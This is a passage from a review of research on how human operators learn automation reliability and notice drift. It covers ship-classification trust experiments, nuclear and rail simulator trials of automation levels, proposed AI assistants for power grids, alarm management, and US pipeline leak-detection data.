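Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments on this question, with data from 240 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia. The students classified ships on a map into six types. After each choice they saw a computer's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated, from 0 to 100 percent, the probability that the computer's next classification would be correct. The computer's accuracy changed without warning:

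- In one experiment it was 90 or 60 percent for the first 40 decisions and 75 percent for the next 80.
- In another it alternated between 95 and 55 percent every 40 decisions, while a comparison group had a steady 75 percent.
- In the last it began at 90 percent, fell to 70, 50 or 30 percent for 40 decisions, and returned to 90 for the final 80.

On average the estimates moved towards the true accuracy, but they lagged behind it and never fully reached it. The computer's most recent answer had a large effect on them. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) reported from two of these experiments that students who had experienced low accuracy gave lower estimates once accuracy was high again. People can therefore trust machines too little as well as too much. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites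 several studies in which people underestimated imperfect automation, perhaps because they had expected it to be flawless.

Strickland and colleagues fitted seven models of learning, plus one with no learning, to each student's estimates. The simplest successful model is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the computer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α (alpha) is the learning rate. This is the same formula as the relearning baseline in the previous section, with α in place of one thirtieth. The model that fitted best overall uses two such rules, one slow and one fast. In this model, the person reports the slow estimate unless the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, in which case they report the fast one.

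The students whose aid fell from 90 to 70 percent accuracy show how this can go wrong. Their fitted values averaged 0.01 for the slow rate, 0.21 for the fast rate and 0.33 for the threshold. Suppose both estimates stand at 90 percent when the computer begins to make mistakes. After two errors in a row, the slow estimate is 88 percent and the fast one is 56. The 32-point gap is just under the threshold, so the person still reports 88. A third error lowers the fast estimate to 44 percent, and the person switches to it. After one correct answer, the gap is below the threshold again and the person returns to the slow estimate, now 87 percent. When 70 percent of the advice is right, 40 decisions may well pass without three consecutive errors, in which case the slow estimate is still about 83 percent at the end of the bad period.

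When accuracy fell to 30 percent, the average values were 0.04, 0.31 and 0.29. At those values, two consecutive errors are enough for a switch, and when seven answers in ten are wrong, two in a row come within the first few decisions. These calculations use group averages, and individuals differed a lot, but the results suggest why people can react strongly to a collapse in accuracy and hardly at all to a modest decline.

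Nearly half of the clearly classifiable students in the group with the smallest drop gave estimates that best fitted the model with no learning. Before blaming them, we can ask how quickly an ideal detector would have noticed. Lorden's bound from the previous section, log γ / I, also works for right and wrong answers. If accuracy falls from 90 percent to p, each answer provides on average

I = p × log(p/0.9) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/0.1)

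units of evidence. The table allows one false alarm in 465 decisions, as in the earlier examples.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Decisions an ideal detector needs | Students best fitted by "no learning" |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 6 | 4% |
| 50% | About 12 | 26% |
| 70% | About 40 | 47% |

The smallest drop lasted exactly 40 decisions, so an ideal detector would have detected it only just before it ended. If one false alarm in 50 decisions were acceptable, the detector would still need about 25. Lack of evidence explains less of the failure among students with the medium drop, because a dozen decisions were enough to detect it and a quarter of these students still showed no sign of learning. The bound is only approximate here, and because the experimenters fixed the number of errors in each set of ten decisions, a student who kept count could have detected a drop sooner than the bound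 implies.

Strickland and colleagues point out that students who weren't trying would also fit the model with no learning. That probably explains some cases, but such students should be about equally common after small and large drops, and the share of students who fit this model rises more than tenfold as the drop gets smaller.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research which found that an aid below about 70 to 75 percent may be worse than none. The drop to 70 percent in the experiment therefore took the computer roughly to the point where it might stop being useful, but many students' estimates did not reflect the drop.

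### Worsening slowly, and without an answer key

All the drops in these experiments were sudden, but drift is usually gradual. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* followed up an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which accuracy changed more gradually. Participants judged whether a briefly displayed pattern contained more blue or more orange, with advice from a computer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the accuracy of the advice either fell from 100 percent to 50 percent in steps of ten points or rose from 50 to 100 in the same steps. Nobody told the participants whether they or the computer had been right.

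Trust fell as the advice got worse, but it also fell in the group whose advice improved from 50 percent. A fall in trust is therefore weak evidence that anyone noticed a decline. Trust did rise in another group, whose advice improved from 70 percent, so bad early advice may lower trust even if the advice then improves.

Experiments with AI assistants show more clearly how much people depend on being told the right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students reasoning questions with two possible answers. Each student discussed five questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. The students had little knowledge to check the model's advice against, since people in a pilot test had got only 47 percent of the questions right. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right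 answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how persuasive the model had become.

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a model 67 percent of the time if it had always been right and 21 percent of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that had always been right. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. The models' accuracy followed a fixed pattern, so the experiments show how people learn an adviser's quality, not how they relearn it after a change. But if people can't tell an adviser that is always wrong from one that is always right, they are unlikely to notice a drop in accuracy from 99 to 95 percent.

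Like the people without feedback, the operator of our pump usually can't tell from the screen that the controller's last correction was a mistake. People in the ship experiments saw the right answer after every decision, so they probably learned faster than most operators could.

### Noticing and still following the advice

People can change their opinion of an aid without changing how they use it. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students accepted the computer's advice more often when they rated it above their own ability. This is sensible, and it means an aid can get considerably worse before anyone should overrule it. Someone who expects to be right 60 percent of the time has no reason to reject a computer whose accuracy has dropped from 90 percent to 70. But after a period of low accuracy, the students' acceptance of the advice also diverged from their estimates of its reliability,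 so researchers can't safely infer one from the other.

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) used public data from five studies with 1,074 people to examine performance instead of opinion. In one study, participants chose chess moves with help from an AI whose advice suddenly became worse. Their performance dropped sharply and then partly recovered. The observation period ended ten trials after the change, too soon to tell whether performance would have recovered fully.

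Two things could produce such a fall. The participants lost good advice, which takes them back to their own level of play, and they may also have followed bad advice, which takes them below it. Only following bad advice is a failure of oversight. To separate the two effects, Liu proposes recording each person's answer before the advice arrives and comparing it with their final answer in the cases where the advice was wrong. If 60 percent of the first answers are right but only 45 percent of the final answers are, the bad advice lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points.

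That comparison can still favour people who ignore all advice. In a study of judgements about art, the participants who performed best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct. They may have had a stricter criterion for accepting any advice without being better at recognising bad advice. In another study, a tutorial on logical reasoning helped people judge their own performance more accurately, but they did no better when the AI was wrong.

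### How often the automation fails

Most of these participants were students, and they met errors far more often than operators of a working plant would. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* describes a military decision task in which 40 of the 200 recommendations in the main part were wrong. In the ship experiments, the students with the smallest drop saw 12 errors in 40 decisions. Our pump controller makes one wrong decision a day, so an operator would have to work 24 twelve-hour shifts to be on duty for 12 errors, and might recognise none of them. *Understanding Is Key* notes that safety-critical systems are likely to be highly reliable.

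Long experience may also change how people learn. One of the models Strickland and colleagues tested assumes that people keep their opinion of a system until the evidence against it passes a threshold, then revise it all at once. The model fitted only a minority of the students, who made at most 160 decisions each. Studies that support it typically give people thousands of trials. The researchers expect that it may fit experienced operators better, because someone who is confident in a system has little reason to keep reassessing it unless something notable happens. A system may drift for months without such an event.

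The students also had no other task. Strickland and colleagues expect people under a heavier workload to stop tracking an aid's accuracy and rely on their earlier opinion of it. They cite Bailey and Scerbo's 2007 work on highly reliable systems as part of the evidence that divided attention causes errors in the use of automation. They also describe a model by Farrell and Lewandowsky in which complacency is a habit of not responding that people learn when the automation is present. An operator could acquire that habit without forming a view of how reliable the controller is, in which case asking the operator about trust would not reveal it.

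## Simulator and control-room trials with professional operators

Unlike those students, professional operators have spent years learning one plant or one stretch of railway, usually work with colleagues, and answer for the consequences. These differences may protect them, but that is harder to test because a trial has to take operators off shift. The trials below tested as few as six signallers or eight nuclear crews.

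### Automation that helps until it fails

If the pressure at our pumping station looks odd, a program could just collect the readings, or it could also analyse them and diagnose a faulty sensor. It could then choose a response, such as slowing the pump, and carry it out. Researchers say the degree of automation is higher when a program takes over later stages of the job, or more of any one stage.

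Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off that many researchers expect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation improves results and reduces workload while it works, but does more harm when it fails, because operators have lost situation awareness, meaning they no longer know what state the plant and the automation are in. This is called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

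The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, published in 2014 by Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation from the lowest degree to the highest, ranked the results, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher score, and −1 means that every increase went with a lower one.

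| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show the direction of an effect but not its size. An experiment that compared two versions scored −1 if people recovered significantly worse with the more automated one, whether they lost two seconds or two minutes. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured recovery. Five of them found the predicted harm, three found practically no relation, and one found the opposite.

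The harm seemed greatest when a program chose actions as well as analysing the situation. Six experiments compared programs that did both with programs that only analysed, and the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. One plausible reason is that people who still have to choose an action must keep up with what is happening. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured recovery, so the −0.90 is weak support for a design rule.

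Only three of the 18 experiments used professionals (military drone operators, air traffic staff and airline pilots). Of these, only the air traffic experiment measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation with the degree of automation. The experiments therefore had not shown that the harmful side of the trade-off, worse performance after a breakdown when more is automated, applies to professionals.

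### Nuclear crews and computerised procedures

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction that situation awareness falls as the degree of automation rises. They studied licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear control room and the behaviour of the plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected changes in workload and in handling failures did not appear.

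*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) gives more results from what is evidently the same experiment, run in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project's laboratory in Norway. Crews followed procedures either by hand or with one of three levels of computer help. The researchers found no effect on response times or task performance. The rise in awareness was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20. The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect more clearly, because they reported more trouble with being out of the loop when the computer did more.

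Wickens and colleagues reply that the trial involved a fault in the plant, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice. A valve failed to close while the crews were testing the plant's pressure relief system, but the computer guiding them through the procedure kept working. Automation that works properly might well make a plant fault easier to handle.

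If our pump wears out while the diagnostic program is working correctly, more help from the program should speed up the diagnosis. But if a technician has entered a wrong pressure limit in the program, more help may cause the operator to miss the problem. We can learn something from the nuclear experiment about the first kind of drift, but very little about the second.

Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of awareness, for which operators reported how important various plant measurements were at that moment. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both sides of a trade-off.

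In a presentation, Jamieson and Skraaning describe three other nuclear simulator studies. In one, at the French utility EDF in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, on awareness or on workload. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures. They were mostly engineers, although a table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators. The reported statistics suggest that there were only six participants.

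In 2009, operators at Halden supervised automation that took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and they stepped in when systems failed. They had no experience of automation that ran the whole plant. A process expert pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track, and the researchers combined these judgements with performance scores, video, simulator logs and interviews. They found 17 cases in which operators had probably fallen out of the loop and 127 in which they had not. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The analysis covered only a high degree of automation, so it can't show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

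In the remaining study, from 1998, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of how many automatic devices were active, how long they ran and how often operators did their work by hand. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any classification of the scenarios. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies, Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to learn from prototypes and experiments in complex settings, and they question how well general models predict anything. Their difficulty means that a manager can't easily rate how automated a whole control room is and infer the risk from that rating, though it doesn't invalidate a comparison of two versions of the same program on the same task.

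Results from nuclear research are also mixed. Tao (2021) tested emergency procedures for a nuclear plant and found that a high level of automation gave good performance and lower mental workload but reduced situation awareness, much as the lumberjack effect predicts.

### Why the nuclear crews might differ

Expertise could explain this, since a licensed operator knows how the plant should respond and can work out what state it is in faster than a student who has just learned a game. The meta-analysis found no sign that its expert studies differed from the rest, but it included only three of them, too few to settle the question. An operator can also know the plant without knowing its automation, as in the 2009 study, where the operators were new to the system they supervised.

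Teamwork could help if one crew member catches what another misses. The engineers in France worked alone and showed no harm from automation. This is slight evidence against the teamwork explanation, but with only six engineers, the trial could hardly have detected anything short of a very large effect.

Better displays might keep operators informed about what the automation is doing. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) reported that such displays helped when the automation controlled individual components. A third experiment did not find the same benefit for automation that carries out procedures. Since the 2020 paper is about procedures, displays are unlikely to explain its result.

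Small samples are a more convincing explanation. Wickens and colleagues point out that each condition had eight crews, possibly too few to reveal differences in how they handled failures. Suppose each of eight crews deals with a fault once with little automation and once with a lot. If the slowdown varies between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average slowdown of about 70 seconds. It would usually miss one of 30 seconds, which could matter a great deal in a rupture.

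The nuclear trials show that the large, consistent harm one might expect from the laboratory correlations is hard to find in a realistic control room, at least when the plant fails but the automation keeps working. They don't show that professionals are immune to that harm.

### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

British signallers already work with several degrees of automation. A signaller's job is to set each train's route through the junctions and decide which train goes first. In manual working, the signaller sets every route on a screen. With auto-routes, the system repeats a fixed path for every train until the signaller cancels it. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) reads the timetable, sets a route for each train and resolves conflicts between trains. In all three, a separate safety system, the interlocking, prevents conflicting routes.

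Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, compared all three on a training simulator that works exactly like a real workstation. The participants were six signallers, each with at least five years' experience at a large London signal box. They ran the same half-hour of the timetable three times, once with each method. Halfway through each run, a researcher announced the closure of a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to route trains around it. They rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and an observer recorded what they were doing.

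| Measure | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Average workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Score against the timetable, whole run | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Time spent sitting back and watching, per quarter-hour | 22 seconds | 3 min 56 s | 6 min 5 s |

More automation made the work easier and the trains more punctual. Workload with ARS remained the lowest of the three even after the closure, but it doubled within a quarter of an hour. The signallers had gone from watching ARS to routing some trains themselves, and Balfe and colleagues suggest that part of the increase was the effort of catching up with the situation.

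These results don't show whether ARS made recovery worse. The simulator gave one score for the whole half-hour, so good performance before the closure could hide bad performance after it. A researcher also announced the closure, so the trial measured the work of responding to a known problem and not how long operators take to notice one.

A reminder is a block that a signaller places on a signal or section of track to stop anyone from setting a route there. Its main purpose is safety, but signallers also use it to keep ARS from making a decision they don't want. With ARS, they spent about 14 seconds per quarter-hour placing reminders, compared with two or three seconds with the other methods. The platform was closed in every run, so the closure alone doesn't explain the difference. An engineer looking for drift could count the logged reminders that don't correspond to any closed track. A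 rising count would suggest that signallers were correcting ARS more often, even if none had reported a fault.

How closely signallers watch seems to depend a lot on the individual. Time spent sitting back with ARS averaged six minutes, with a standard deviation of four and a half. In *Structured observations of automation use*, Balfe, Wilson and colleagues observed experienced signallers in four real signalling centres for 90 minutes each. Every five seconds, they recorded whether the signaller was intervening, monitoring, communicating, planning or doing nothing related to the task. They found clear differences in activity even when workstation conditions were very similar. Signallers who intervened more also differed from the others on some aspects of trust, but the study can't show whether they intervened because they distrusted the system or distrusted it because they had often had to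 intervene.

*Development of design principles for automated systems in transport control* (2011) reports in-depth interviews with ten users of ARS. An important theme was whether they understood the system and could predict what it would do. According to Balfe and colleagues, earlier research of this kind suggested that automation had reduced signallers' physical work but perhaps increased their mental work, because they had to think ahead to what it might do. That research also found that automation did not reduce workload during disruption, which conflicts with the simulator results. The simulated disruption was a single 15-minute platform closure, with few phone calls and no complicated rules to apply, so the interviews may give a better picture of serious disruption.

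Prediction matters because it gives the signaller a baseline. Someone who expects ARS to hold a freight train for an express will notice when it stops. A signaller who has never understood why ARS holds trains has no reason to find the new behaviour odd, and may put up with it or place another reminder.

### How many alarms an operator can answer

These trials varied the automation but not the number of alarms. A simulator experiment on alarm load could test a prediction from the earlier queue formula. An operator who takes 45 seconds on average to deal with an alarm can handle about 13 in ten minutes.

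| Alarms per ten minutes | Predicted average wait before the operator starts on one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27 seconds |
| 10 | 2 min 15 s |
| 12 | 6 min 45 s |
| 15 | Grows for as long as the load lasts |

At 15 alarms per ten minutes, the operator has to ignore about one in nine to stop the backlog from growing. An experiment therefore needs to record both response times and missed alarms. Operators who silence the alarms they consider unimportant can answer the others quickly, and an average over only the answered alarms would make them appear to be coping. The session also has to be long, because a half-hour scenario would end before the backlog had built up.

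### Proposals for AI assistants

The newest systems use machine learning to recommend actions to operators. AI4REALNET is a European project on such assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic, whose partners include the grid companies TenneT and RTE and the Swiss railway SBB. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the project's assistants should work with people. It is a design proposal, not a trial, so it can't show whether operators would notice a bad recommendation.

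In their design, the assistant anticipates problems and recommends actions, and the human operator can question it and give feedback. Other parts of the system monitor the assistant's behaviour and check the final decision against standards for trustworthiness. The interface is meant to support the operator's own learning in four ways:

- It explains the assistant's recommendations.
- It lets operators explore a problem for themselves.
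- It asks them to reflect or contribute.
- It shows them patterns in their own decisions, including possible biases.

The trials above give some reason for caution about the explanations, because clearer displays didn't reliably help with automation that carries out procedures. Learning from feedback is also risky. An operator who is used to a pressure sensor that reads low may reject correct warnings about it, and an assistant that learns from those rejections will also come to treat the low readings as normal and stop giving the warnings.

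Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe an earlier proposal by Marot and colleagues, in which an assistant warns grid operators in advance when its confidence in its own action is low, so that they have time to re-engage. This works only if the assistant's confidence is low when its action is likely to be wrong, and a model that has drifted can be wrong with high confidence. GridOptions, a tool that one grid company has installed in its control room, instead shows operators evidence for and against several options.

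American researchers have similar plans for language models. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose a system called eGridGPT to support decisions in transmission control rooms, and discuss using generative AI to relate SCADA alarms to the actions available to operators. The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, so a program that sorts through the data is appealing. Choi and colleagues regard testing, validation and human oversight as crucial.

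A trial that only counted how often operators accept such a system's recommendations would reveal little about oversight, because acceptance rises both when the advice improves and when operators stop checking it. Researchers could distinguish the two by using Liu's method of recording people's answers before the advice arrives, provided that some of the recommendations were wrong.

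## Field studies and surveys of control rooms at work

Field studies rarely measure how long operators take to notice a fault or to act on it, because nobody in a working control room knows when a fault began until someone finds it. Researchers using a simulator know because they introduced the fault themselves. Field studies can show how operators arrange their work, how many alarms they receive, and who was first to find a known fault.

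### How operators adjust their own alarms

The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) reports that operators of a particle accelerator use alarms as a checklist of corrective actions and bypass, or switch off, the ones that don't suit the current experiment. The right combination of active alarms changes often, and the control room has no proper reference for checking it. Several operators said they had to remember which alarms should be on. Those who had to bypass many typically wrote a personal list.

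One operator bypassed an alarm, forgot about it, and remembered only after noticing an irregularity in the system. Such a slip may lose a few minutes or, in extreme cases, the beam. The operator noticed the problem without the alarm, which is encouraging, but the example is known only for that reason. If a forgotten bypass had hidden a fault that staff later blamed on something else, no operator could have told the researchers about it.

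Bypassing an alarm is often sensible, since one that sounds throughout an experiment makes the others harder to hear. The rail signallers' reminders served a similar purpose. In both cases the operator adapts the system to the job. The reason may exist only in that person's memory, in which case the next shift won't know why an alarm is silent.

The style guide recommends replacing the bypass with alarms that operators can customise, so that the system keeps track of special conditions. Operators would then have less to remember, but somebody would still have to update the system when the experiment changed. Pipeline setups also change less often than accelerator setups, so pipeline operators probably have fewer bypasses to remember but must remember each one for longer.

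### Why control rooms have so many alarms

Every alarm in older control rooms needed a light, wiring and space on a panel board, and adding one often meant giving up another. Engineers can now add an alarm on a computer by typing in a limit. Installers got into the habit of setting alarms at 20 and 80 percent of each instrument's range, and companies often responded to a mistake by adding another alarm.

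Alarm management means deciding which alarms to keep and making those useful. An alarm is justified if the operator needs to respond to the condition and has enough time to do so. At our pumping station, a high-pressure alarm is justified if the operator can slow the pump before the pipe is in danger. An alarm for the pump starting isn't justified when the operator started it seconds earlier, because no response is needed.

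Nuisance alarms keep sounding when no action is needed. A standing or stale alarm stays on for hours or days, perhaps because a station is out of service, and meanwhile it can't draw attention to anything new. An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than the operator can handle them. If a pump trips, for example, low flow and low pressure may set off alarms all along the line. Engineers can suppress the alarms that only follow from the first one and keep them in the log for later. Industry guidance on alarms includes EEMUA 191 in Britain and ISA-18.2 in the United States.

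Companies can also rank their alarms. The NTSB describes an oil company that used three levels. The lowest covered normal operations and might need no action, the middle covered equipment in trouble, and the highest covered possible loss of product and legal requirements. Operators had to act on the highest-level alarms and document what they did. More than a quarter of the companies in the board's survey did not prioritise alarms.

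After the Gramercy accident, the company involved reviewed its leak alarms and reduced them from between 150 and 200 a day to 60, or one every 24 minutes. That is still about 22,000 a year. If the company had one real leak a year and it set off ten alarms, only about one alarm in 2,200 would signal a real leak.

The effect on detection depends on how the company reduced the number of alarms. Removing duplicates doesn't impair detection, but raising the alarm limits makes the system slower to pick up small leaks. Both changes lower the alarm count, so the count alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

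### Inside pipeline control rooms

For its 2005 study, the NTSB reviewed accidents, visited 12 pipeline companies and interviewed 69 people, including operators, supervisors and SCADA managers, according to the executive summary. It also surveyed control centres, and 87 percent of those it targeted responded. With a response rate that high, self-selection is unlikely to have had much effect, but the companies were describing their own practices to a federal agency.

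During site visits, nine of 12 operators listed alarms among the most important SCADA features for preventing accidents. Yet of the 78 control centres that answered a question about reviewing alarms, 26 had no plan for doing so. One site labelled its alarms with codes that helped the SCADA manager diagnose software but didn't help the operator understand the pipeline.

Training coordinators told the NTSB that operators had most difficulty understanding leak-detection tools and trend screens. This matters for drift because trend screens are the display best suited to finding slow changes. The rise in our pump's speed from 80 to 82 percent over six weeks would never trigger an ordinary alarm, but it would show up as a slope on a trend screen.

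Simple changes to a display can save operators from having to compare readings themselves. One company showed the volumes entering and leaving a section of pipe on one screen, which helped its operators find leaks quickly. On other systems, an operator might have to find the two numbers on separate screens and subtract one from the other, which they would do only if they had a reason to check.

Leak-detection software worked quickly in several of the accidents the board investigated. It detected the Winchester leak in one minute, the Gramercy and Cohasset leaks in three, and the Bellingham leak in 13. But the Winchester operators then took two hours to shut down the line, so instant detection could have saved only one minute.

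Fatigue may lengthen both delays. Eleven of the 12 companies used rotating 12-hour shifts, and ten of 18 operators complained of night work or lack of sleep. In a study cited by the NTSB, petrochemical workers rated their own alertness on a ten-point scale. On night shifts, ratings fell from 8.1 in the second hour to 5.1 in the tenth, while day workers stayed alert. The board couldn't estimate how much fatigue contributed to pipeline accidents because the federal report form had no question about work schedules.

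At the remaining company, an operator watched the pipeline during business hours. The SCADA system sent alarms to a receptionist or an answering service, who passed them to the operator on call. When nobody is watching, detection depends entirely on the alarms, so a change too slow to set one off will go unnoticed at least until morning.

### The American control-room rule

The NTSB recommended in 2005 that the government require alarm reviews and training with simulated leaks. Hart Energy's *Managing SCADA Alarms*, a trade article, traces the demand for better alarm management to a 2006 act of Congress that referred to those recommendations. The regulator, PHMSA, issued its final rule, *Pipeline Safety*, in 2009. Companies had until August 2012 to meet the alarm requirements, nearly seven years after the NTSB called for them.

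The monthly lists of inhibited alarms and forced values, and the yearly checks of alarm settings, are only part of what the rule requires. According to the eCFR, each company must also have a written alarm plan, review its effectiveness every year, and correct the deficiencies it finds. Several other duties bear on drift or delay:

- Staff must compare the SCADA display with the equipment in the field whenever they add or move equipment.
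- Field workers must contact the control room when they make changes that affect it.
- Training must include simulated abnormal conditions, on a computer or as a tabletop exercise.
- Shift schedules must leave operators enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep.

Companies must also check at least once a year that each operator's workload leaves enough time to analyse alarms and react. A check based only on yearly averages could easily miss periods of overload. An operator who averages two alarms every ten minutes has plenty of time, but may receive 15 in the ten minutes after a pump trips, so the company also needs to look at the worst periods.

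Slides published by the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission describe one company's monthly review. Staff draw up action plans for the ten points that produce the most alarms. With a SCADA analyst, they also go through false alarms, stale alarms, and points that somebody has inhibited, taken off scan or set by hand. This should catch a forgotten bypass like the one at the accelerator within about a month. But the top-ten list would miss our pressure sensor if it read 3 bar low while the controller held the reading at 60 bar, because the sensor would produce no alarms.

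We don't know whether the rule has made operators faster, and no public evaluation of its effect seems to exist. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that PHMSA had set no performance measures for a different rule, issued in 2019 for liquid pipelines. Long delays still happen. Off Huntington Beach, California, in 2021, the response to a series of leak alarms included 14 hours of troubleshooting before the final shutdown, according to the NTSB. One accident can't show that the rule failed, since we don't know how many leaks operators handled promptly because of it.

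### Who finds a pipeline leak first

American pipeline companies must report who identified each leak, which gives researchers a rare chance to compare control rooms with everyone else who might notice a fault. Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012) analysed these reports for PHMSA in *Leak Detection Study*. They counted 197 releases from hazardous-liquid pipelines along the right-of-way, the strip of land a pipeline runs through, between January 2010 and early July 2012. They separately examined 28 large releases from the pipe itself, each above the average of 29,230 gallons (about 110 cubic metres).

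| First to identify the release | All 197 releases | The 28 large releases |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | 10 (5%) | 2 (7%) |
| Leak-detection software or other SCADA information | 23 (12%) | 11 (39%) |
| Other company staff and contractors, including patrols | 52 (26%) | 7 (25%) |
| Members of the public | 45 (23%) | 3 (11%) |
| Emergency services | 14 (7%) | 5 (18%) |
| Whoever damaged the pipe | 11 (6%) | 0 |
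| Pressure test or other means | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| Not recorded | 32 (16%) | 0 |

Operators and their software were the first to identify 17 percent of all releases and 46 percent of the large ones. The overall share rises to 20 percent if we leave out reports that named no finder. Software and SCADA readings account for nearly all of the difference between small and large releases. Other staff found about a quarter in both groups, and the public and emergency services together found about 30 percent in both.

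SCADA information helped to detect 19 of the large releases, but the control room was the first to identify only 13. So in at least six cases the control room had some sign of the leak, but somebody else identified it first. The sign may have come too late, or the operator may have seen it and not recognised it. Shaw and colleagues add that procedures seem to have allowed operators to ignore alarms, restart pumps or open a valve during several large releases, which made the spills bigger.

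Control rooms identified about 16 percent of releases from long-distance gas pipelines and less than 1 percent of those from local distribution networks, where emergency services reported most releases. One reason for these low rates is that gas compresses easily, so a leak far from a sensor may hardly change the pressure reading there.

These counts show who noticed a release first, but little about how long anyone took. Companies had to report when they identified a release, when staff reached the site, and when they shut down the pipeline, but not when the control room became aware of the release or how long the operator took to acknowledge it. The NTSB had suggested in 2005 that the reporting form include both the detection time and the estimated start of the leak.

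Shaw and colleagues could calculate a shutdown time above zero for 68 of the liquid releases. It was under 15 minutes for 32 of them and between 15 and 40 minutes for 27. Eight took more than an hour, and the longest took 44 and a half hours. In another 47 reports, the company gave the same time for identification and shutdown. Some of those operators probably acted at once. But if a company records the identification time only when the operator is sure of a leak, the data omit any delay before that point, such as the hour at Gramercy.

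These times can be misleading. In the largest spill, an Enbridge pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and released 843,444 gallons. The reported time for staff to reach the site after identification was zero minutes, the same as for the smallest release, of 0.42 gallons.

Discussion of control-room performance on American pipelines would benefit from newer data. The 2010–2012 reports end a few weeks before the deadline for the rule's alarm requirements, so they could serve as a baseline for measuring changes after it. PHMSA still publishes the incident files, which it last modified in February 2026, so researchers could repeat the count for later years.

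### Why the answer depends on the size of the leak

Leak-detection software typically compares the volume entering a section of pipe with the volume leaving it. According to Shaw and colleagues, meter error and uncertainty about how much liquid the pipe holds limit the software's sensitivity, and both grow with the flow. Watching pressure and flow alone will catch large ruptures at best.

Suppose a pipeline carries 1,000 cubic metres an hour and the meters at its two ends can disagree by 1 percent when nothing is wrong. A leak of less than 10 cubic metres (about 2,640 gallons) an hour is then within the normal disagreement. Half of the 132 releases from pipe in the federal data totaled 1,004 gallons or less, an amount that a leak just under that limit would release in about 23 minutes. Comparing the meters over a longer period helps reveal the leak if the disagreement is random, but not if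 one meter always reads slightly low.

Even strict requirements leave small leaks for other people to find. After the Bellingham accident, Washington State required companies to be able to locate a leak of 8 percent of maximum flow within 15 minutes, according to the NTSB. If our line's maximum is 1,000 cubic metres an hour, a system that just met this standard would let about 5,300 gallons escape before locating the leak, five times the median release. A nearby farmer who smells fuel or sees a dead patch of grass can find a much slower leak.

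The control room's share therefore depends heavily on the reporting threshold, which the Bureau of Transportation Statistics gives as 5 gallons, with exceptions for events such as fires, injuries and costly damage. If the law required reports only of large spills, the share would rise from about a sixth to nearly half, even though no control room had improved. If it required reports of even a cupful, the share would fall towards zero.

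A release's size also depends partly on who finds the leak and when. The reports record the total volume lost, which is the rate multiplied by the time. Our hidden leak of 2,640 gallons an hour would pass the 29,230-gallon average in about 11 hours if nobody found it. A rupture that released ten times as much per hour would stay below the average if the operator stopped it within an hour. So some ruptures that the control room caught quickly count as small releases, and some slow leaks that it missed count as large ones. The 46 percent is therefore not the chance that a control room will be first to notice a rupture, which could well be higher.

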